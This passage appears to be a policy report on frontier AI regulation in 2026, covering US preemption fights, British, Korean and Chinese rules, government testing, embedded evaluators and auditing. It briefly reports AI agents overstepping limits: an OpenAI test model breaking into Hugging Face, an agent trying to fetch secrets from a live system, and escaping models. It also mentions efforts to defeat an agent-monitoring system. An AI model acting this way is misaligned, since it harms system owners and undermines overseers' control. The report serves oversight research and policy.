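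The senators had not decided how much power to give the government or who would run the tests. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that they also disagreed about how far the bill should go. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

### Which state laws would Congress override?

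Federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred state laws on how developers build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban. Saxena reports that the ban would have covered the three frontier safety laws, a California law on publishing summaries of training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

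The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects, but its ban on state rules has no end date. States could not adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. Laws that protect minors, and general laws that do not single out AI developers, would still be allowed.

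The clause might not do what its sponsors intended. A "new" duty could be any duty that the federal act doesn't contain, or only one that a state creates after the act passes. On the second reading, SB 53 would stay in force. A state could also argue that a developer's duty to follow its own framework is not about disclosure, audits or incidents. The same argument might save SB 53's whistleblower protections. That would matter because the June draft had such protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, but the FRONTIER Act has none.

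A state might even be able to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as California's SB 1047 would have done. But it could not require a licence, because the clause expressly covers certification and other approval as a condition of release.

The ban on state laws has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. If the ban covers existing laws, a company could spend most of that year with no enforceable duty to have a framework.

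Trahan now wants to keep stronger state laws. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised bill that would create a federal "floor", overriding only weaker state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. She had not released the bill's text by the end of November.

Under a federal floor, courts would also need a way to compare laws. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, but SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. If courts compared the laws rule by rule, California would lose its deadline and keep its whistleblower rules. If they compared whole statutes, they would have to decide which was more protective overall.

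### One national rule or state experiments?

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues for one set of rules that companies can follow in all 50 states. He warns that differing definitions and requirements burden small businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

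The argument about small businesses is weak for the three state frontier laws, because they are similar and place their heaviest duties on very large companies. A better argument for national rules is that a model released in California can cause harm in Ohio. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and technical staff that most states lack. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

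Fiefia objects that states act as "laboratories of democracy" while Congress does nothing. He said that three years, the length of the freeze in the June draft, "is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act supports his point about experiments, because much of its definition of catastrophic risk comes from California, and its 72-hour deadline and annual audit already appear in Illinois law. A permanent ban would stop states from testing further improvements.

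Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. This would give companies a more uniform standard without the blanket ban on state laws, but they would still face uncertainty because any state could add to the national rules.

### The executive order against state AI laws

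In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

The order does not repeal any state law. Only Congress can preempt state law by statute, and only a court can strike a law down. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed treating laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal rules. Butler opposes that proposal on the same grounds in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

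But political and legal pressure can weaken or stop state laws without a court ruling. In May, Colorado replaced its act with a weaker law before any court had decided the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the act. In Utah, Fiefia's bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

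### The White House accord

The administration prefers voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to set up a scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order rules out using the scheme for mandatory licensing.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord did not rule out future regulation but consisted largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments.

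The accord is firmer on outside checks than undertaking VIII, which leaves them optional. According to AP, however, it has no equivalent of undertakings II and IV, which cover thresholds and holding models back. It also covers six companies instead of twenty, and no regulator can enforce it.

### What could pass in the new Congress?

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Instead, Congress turned to other AI matters. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) records that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes rules on data centres' energy costs. In early December, lawmakers held two hearings with Nvidia's chief executive about Chinese access to advanced chips.

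Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which Democrats cannot reach alone. Cruz has said he hopes the parties will agree on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Agreement may depend on the terms of preemption, since Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further than federal law.

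## What have Britain, South Korea and China done?

Under the Seoul commitments, a company's home government may help it set thresholds and may see details that are withheld from the public, but only a law can require the company to involve its government. By early December 2026, South Korea had a law in force on the risks of the largest models, though it may not yet have covered any Korean model. China had strict rules for AI services, but they mainly concerned content. Britain had neither kind of rule, although its government had promised binding rules in 2024.

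### Britain's promise of a law

The Conservative government that co-hosted the summit lost power six weeks later. Labour had promised in its election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme, the new government repeated the aim in weaker terms, promising to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

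The bill never appeared. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the government had reportedly delayed its consultation into the new year. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to cover systems such as ChatGPT. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed there would be no bill. When asked for a timetable the next month, the government told Parliament in a written answer that it "does not speculate on legislation" ahead of future sessions.

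Ministers gave a fuller reason in another written answer in February 2026. Because AI has so many applications, they said, regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of systems at the point of use. This makes sense for a bank's lending software or a hospital's diagnostic tool, since financial and medical regulators already understand those settings, but it works poorly for the few companies that Labour had singled out. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing and had no customers, so a regulator overseeing AI at the point of use would not have been watching it. In a House of Lords debate in July, the government instead pointed to a planned "regulation for growth Bill", meant to help the country benefit from AI.

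The summer's break-ins increased the pressure. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Three days later the government published an AI policy update that listed no frontier bill. The government also declined to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but left room for narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). On 14 September, after an inquiry into human rights and AI regulation, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that still could not agree how far its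 rules should go or which risks they should address.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the government's answer on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Britain created an inspectorate to enforce them. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but put equal weight on expertise such as that of the AI Security Institute. He told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. This is close to undertaking IV, but it was not a legal requirement.

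Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She told the technology site ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that even the proposed incident reports might come only from the operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked.

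### What the British cyber bill could add

A week after the speech, on 19 October, the government proposed an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for services such as energy, water and health. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would settle the details later through secondary legislation and a consultation with industry.

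Two commentators disagree about how much power the amendment gives the government. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. If a British energy company used an AI model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

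Both wrote opinion pieces, and Miller's company, HelmGuard, gives him a commercial interest in agent security. But the two accounts may be compatible, since a broad power can have modest effects until ministers write the regulations. The government has not made its intentions clear. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

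Miller also points to a gap in the reporting of near misses. One of HelmGuard's own agents tried to fetch secrets from a live system, but the company's defences stopped it. Because the attempt caused no incident, a company in that position could choose whether to report it. A developer that contained an escaping model just in time could likewise choose not to report it, although the near miss would be a useful warning.

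Smith objects mainly that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that regulation slows their arrival. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union. A delay could matter if defenders need the newest model to find software flaws before attackers do. But about nine in ten releases still reached the EU on time, despite its stricter rules.

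ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as upcoming on 1 December. By either commentator's account, the amendment would not require companies to publish a framework or to withhold a model that exceeds their own threshold.

### The proposal for a British regulator

In mid-November the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade proposed a law that would go much further. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. As the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out, a new regulator could:

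- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit a model's deployment;
- suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control.

The second and third powers together cover both halves of undertaking IV. The committee also wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply the evidence, and the separate regulator would enforce the limits. Companies would no longer choose their own thresholds, as they do under undertaking II. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but MPs also heard that the companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

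The committee listed ten gaps in the present system. Several match gaps in the Seoul text, such as having no controls on internal deployment and no duty to report near misses. One goes beyond the Seoul text and concerns models whose release nobody can reverse. A regulator can order a company to switch off a service such as ChatGPT, but once people have downloaded an open model's weights, the developer cannot get the copies back. The decision before release therefore matters more for open models.

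A British regulator, like the European Commission, would have little power over development abroad. No company headquartered in Britain signed the commitments. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the signatory was its American parent, Google.

Ministers do not have to accept the committee's advice. On 30 November Liam Byrne, one of its members, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, how Britain would deal with systems that advance faster than people's ability to keep them safe. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham replied by quoting a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development.

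The government announced a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles for it:

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
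4. AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third principles would strengthen undertakings VII and VIII, but the list contains no threshold and no promise to withhold a model. In Britain, Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with testing. That testing depends on others' consent. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had for a time blocked foreign bodies from testing leading American models.

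### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after it co-hosted the summit. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the industry and places duties on developers and on companies that build AI into their products.

Article 32 comes closest to the Seoul commitments. The developer of a very large AI system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. This makes parts of undertakings I and III legally binding, and gives the government information that undertaking VII largely lets the company decide whether to share. As in the EU, the duty to reduce risk does not depend on what the company promised in its own framework. But the Act does not define how much risk is too much, and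 Article 32 does not require developers to abandon a model.

The government set the scope in an enforcement decree, which covers systems that meet three conditions. A system's training must have taken at least 10²⁶ operations, it must use the most advanced technology, and it must pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The compute threshold is of the same order of magnitude as those in the American state laws. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, would need more than nine months to reach it. A developer above the threshold could still argue that its system is not advanced or dangerous enough to be covered.

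The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and it applies to three failures: not telling users that they are dealing with AI where the Act requires it, not appointing a local representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. If a company neglects its duties under Article 32, the ministry therefore has to investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys.

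The order itself may influence companies more than the fine, especially Korean companies that deal with the ministry regularly. But this process is mostly on hold, because the government promised a grace period of at least one year for fines. During that time it planned to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious rights violations. The first fines therefore could not come before late January 2027.

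Neither Naver nor Samsung is known to have trained a model above the compute threshold, so the safety duties probably do not affect them yet. Both must still follow the Act's ordinary transparency rules, for example by telling customers when a product uses generative AI. Naver's published safety framework remains voluntary. Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on devices, and Article 32 does not require a broader one unless Samsung trains a much larger model. South Korea has made some of the promises binding in principle, but this has changed little for the two Korean companies that made them.

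### China's binding rules

China controls the release of AI services more tightly than Britain or South Korea. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Like the licences discussed earlier, these rules let officials keep a service from launching.

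But officials look mainly for other dangers. The national standard for these services focuses on training data and on harmful output, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and privacy violations. A model could pass by refusing political questions and still be able to help an expert attack a power grid. The measures also exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do not cover the first half of undertaking IV.

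The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignores it will struggle to pass the assessment. If the authorities added tests for dangerous capabilities to that assessment, the tests could become compulsory in practice without a new statute.

China's legislature also added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The article supports AI research and calls for better monitoring and assessment of risks. It sets goals for the state but does not require developers to adopt thresholds or hold back a model.

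### China's voluntary commitments and guidance

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close links to the government. The signatories included Zhipu, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do and support safety research.

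These promises overlap with undertakings I, III, VI and VII. They do not commit the companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to stop if they cannot reduce it, which are the two undertakings that matter most for a dangerous model. As with the Seoul commitments, no regulator can penalise a company for breaking these promises.

Chinese institutions have since published more detailed guidance. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers misuse for weapons and loss of human control. Two months earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI had published a framework that looks much more like those promised in Seoul, with "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" for early warning. But the laboratory did not sign the Seoul commitments, and its framework is voluntary. METR's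 list includes no frameworks from the three Chinese companies that did sign.

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to connect safety frameworks to existing Chinese law. China manages floods, epidemics and industrial accidents in four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. The authorities are extending this system to AI but have not worked out how prevention and warning would operate. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety frameworks could fill this gap.

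To prevent harm, a developer would test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and prepare safeguards for each level of risk. A test result above a threshold would serve as a warning and trigger measures agreed in advance. For example, if a model became able to take over a weakly defended network, the developer might have to alert the authorities and restrict access before anyone had used the model in an attack.

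The proposal has a political advantage because it builds on a system Chinese officials already know instead of importing a foreign one. An emergency system also has people whose job is to act on warnings, which the Seoul commitments lack. But this fit is only an argument for such a rule. Someone would still have to choose the thresholds and check the tests, and dangerous capability evaluations are much harder to interpret than flood gauges.

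### Which rules reach which companies

Governments other than a company's own can also bind it. The EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. South Korea's Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and it requires large foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative. China can block foreign services that break its rules.

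This matters most for companies whose home governments require little. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended, and the United Arab Emirates has relied on strategies and principles for AI. Cohere and G42 would still have to meet the EU's duties if they offered Europeans a model with systemic risk, though a company can avoid those duties by leaving the EU market.

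The table shows the main binding rule on severe AI risks in each signatory's home jurisdiction. Companies must also follow general laws, such as those on fraud, privacy and product safety.

| Home government | Signatories | Binding rule at home |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | No federal statute. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations, and New York and Illinois follow from 2027 |
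| China | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI | None aimed at severe risks from frontier models. Public services need a security assessment, mainly of content |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | AI Basic Act, for advanced and risky systems from 10²⁶ operations. No fines until at least late January 2027 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | No frontier AI statute |
| Canada | Cohere | No frontier AI statute |
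| France | Mistral AI | The EU's AI Act, for models with systemic risk |

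## Who should check the companies' claims?

A developer that says a model is safe to release may be wrong because its tests missed a dangerous ability, its staff skipped a step that its safety framework requires, or the framework tolerates too much risk. Each of these mistakes takes a different kind of check to catch.

| Job | Question | Outsiders who do it in late 2026 | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
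| Testing | What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? | Government institutes and private evaluators | In Britain and the United States, the developer's consent; in the EU, the Commission can order an evaluation |
| Compliance audit | Did the company do what its framework says? | A few reviewers, where the company's own policy provides for them | Illinois law, from 2028 |
| Review of the framework | Would following it keep the risk tolerable? | Researchers who score published frameworks, and the EU's AI Office | The EU's AI Act |

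Of these checks, compliance audits matter most for a law that holds companies to their own frameworks, but they are the least developed. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues that such reviews can make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and give outsiders better grounds for believing that they do. The drawbacks are the cost and the risk of leaking secrets or damaging a company's reputation. Homewood and colleagues think methods from other industries can partly reduce these problems.

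### Testing by governments

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release under agreements with developers. Neither institute has a legal right to demand a model, and a company that refuses faces no penalty. When developers were slow to give the British institute the access they had promised at Bletchley, the government could not legally compel them. The US executive order of June 2026 also kept early access voluntary. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation.

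Consent also affects what the institutes can find out. AISI could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to take OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. Even if AISI had found a serious flaw, OpenAI would have had no duty to act on it.

Unlike private testers, government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and don't need a developer's fees to stay in business. A statute could give a government institute the right to test the finished model with its final safeguards, and a fixed number of days to do it. Without that right, the institute has to accept whatever version and timetable the developer offers.

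### What outsiders could see after the Hugging Face break-in

Private evaluators also depend on invitations. METR acknowledges in its *Featured Research* that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Besides testing models, in 2026 it reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports and tried to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

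METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much an outsider can learn without legal powers. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

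The three researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that their report warned that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the analysis used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The researchers also relied on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

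OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also admitted worrying that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and this worry influenced how they wrote and redacted it. That pressure would exist even if OpenAI had paid for nothing, because an evaluator that needs a developer's invitation has a reason to keep that developer happy.

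### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and ask staff about decisions, while conventional testers usually see a model shortly before release.

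The companies soon tried to limit what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text.

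The companies do have secrets to protect. An evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. One proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks. But there are few qualified evaluators, and an evaluator who sees only one company cannot compare its practices with its rivals' practices.

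Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators argue that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Faculty may do honest work, but a critical report could put a much larger relationship at risk. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

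OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Most of them are studying alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview |
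| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | The first phase covers only this run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

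Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, which is much more than most outside testers can see.

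Assessors still have much less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

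Apollo did win some useful protections. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

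But thezvi also notes that none of the four pilot projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The pilots may still reveal a great deal about OpenAI's models.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The whistleblower rules in SB 53 and the Illinois act offer little help because neither law lists outside evaluators or auditors among the people employees can safely report to. A legislature that wants auditors to learn from staff should add both groups to that list.

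### What Illinois will require from 2028

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that later grows into this category has 90 days before the duty applies. The clause sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires companies to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports and avoid misleading statements. The deadlines for reporting incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the required audit does not cover them. An auditor could find a company compliant with Section 10 even if it had failed to tell the state about a serious incident.

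The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including full versions of documents that the public sees only with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking or copying. The clause does not mention interviews or direct use of a model. An auditor could argue that test logs and internal messages are necessary materials, but the text gives less support for a right to question staff.

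Even so, this access could make a difference in the case of the imaginary developer that promised not to release a model able to take over a network "reliably". A regulator who read only the published framework would not know that the developer's staff had judged the model to be over the threshold. An auditor with the internal records could find that assessment and would have to describe any material departure from the framework. If the staff had recorded no view, the auditor might accept the company's reading of "reliably", because Illinois does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

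The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Under the statute, the state too receives a redacted copy, although the National Law Review describes the full reports as going to the state. Even access on request is subject to the permitted redactions, which the developer makes itself on much the same grounds as under SB 53. If the developer removed the details of a breach, the Attorney General would need some other investigative power to obtain them.

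### California's rules for auditors

California's two laws of September 2026 regulate auditors, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free from the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons including misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

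The law expressly does not require an audit to develop or deploy a model. Its main incentive to get one comes from lawsuits. If someone claims that a model caused harm, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer might therefore pay for an audit to help show that it had been careful. This incentive is weak when the company thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, and it may be strongest for companies that already expect to pass.

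AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. People can report misconduct by an auditor, and the state can remove an offender from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can qualify for an exemption from some but not all of the rules.

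An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while working on the audit. People change employers quickly in this small field. Singer and colleagues list one member of their writing group who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has joined OpenAI. An auditor who hopes to make a similar move may avoid offending a possible future employer, even if they never discuss a job during the audit.

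The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its representative argued that a register without objective standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. The objection is reasonable, since a register identifies auditors without defining a good audit. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing companies to help identify standards. If the criteria are ready in time, developers could use California's designated organisations for their Illinois audits.

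### Does the comparison with financial auditing hold?

Supporters of AB 1405 compared AI audits with financial audits. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition told lawmakers that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". Companies pay for their own financial audits too, so an audit isn't worthless just because the audited company paid for it.

However, financial auditing relies on rules that took decades and several scandals to develop. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. In response, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect auditors and banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. The table compares the resulting rules with the new state laws.

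| What an audit needs | Illinois's annual audit | California's two laws | Audits of US listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | No general right to a developer's records in SB 813 | Company records, with a ban on misleading the auditor |
| Competence | Experience working with experts on frontier model safety | State criteria for designated organisations | Licensed accountants, with inspections of their firms |
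| Independence | No financial interest on either side, and no fee that depends on the result | Rules on conflicts, and no fee that depends on the result for designated organisations | A ban on most consulting, and a committee of independent directors that hires the auditor |
| A standard to audit against | The statute and the developer's own framework | Standards still to come | Public accounting rules |
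| Consequences of a false report | None in the audit clause | Loss of designation or registration, and possible referral to the Attorney General | Penalties, loss of licence and lawsuits by investors |

The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on standards. An accountant checks a company's profits against rules that the company did not write. In Illinois, the developer's own framework supplies many of the promises that the auditor checks, so a developer with a lax framework can earn a clean report. The public may then mistake a finding of compliance for a finding that the model is safe.

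AI auditors also have very few possible clients. A large accounting firm can survive losing one client, but an organisation that audits only frontier developers may depend on two or three. Suppose it earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. Reporting a serious breach could cost it $25 million. If a cover-up had a one-in-five chance of being discovered, the auditor would have to lose more than $125 million upon discovery for reporting to make more financial sense.

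Liability alone cannot give a small non-profit that incentive, because it could never pay such a sum. A large consultancy could pay and has a valuable reputation to protect, but it may also sell the developer other services. Illinois bans a "financial interest" between auditor and developer, which clearly covers shares but may not cover a joint business group like Anthropic and Accenture's. California's AB 1405 also covers business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair independence.

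Violations that an auditor misses may also be less likely to be discovered than in finance. A company that invents profits will often run out of cash, which gives its investors good reason to investigate. A developer can skip a safety test and release a model that never causes a disaster, so nobody learns that the auditor missed the violation. A public body should therefore repeat a sample of audits, with the same access as the original auditor.

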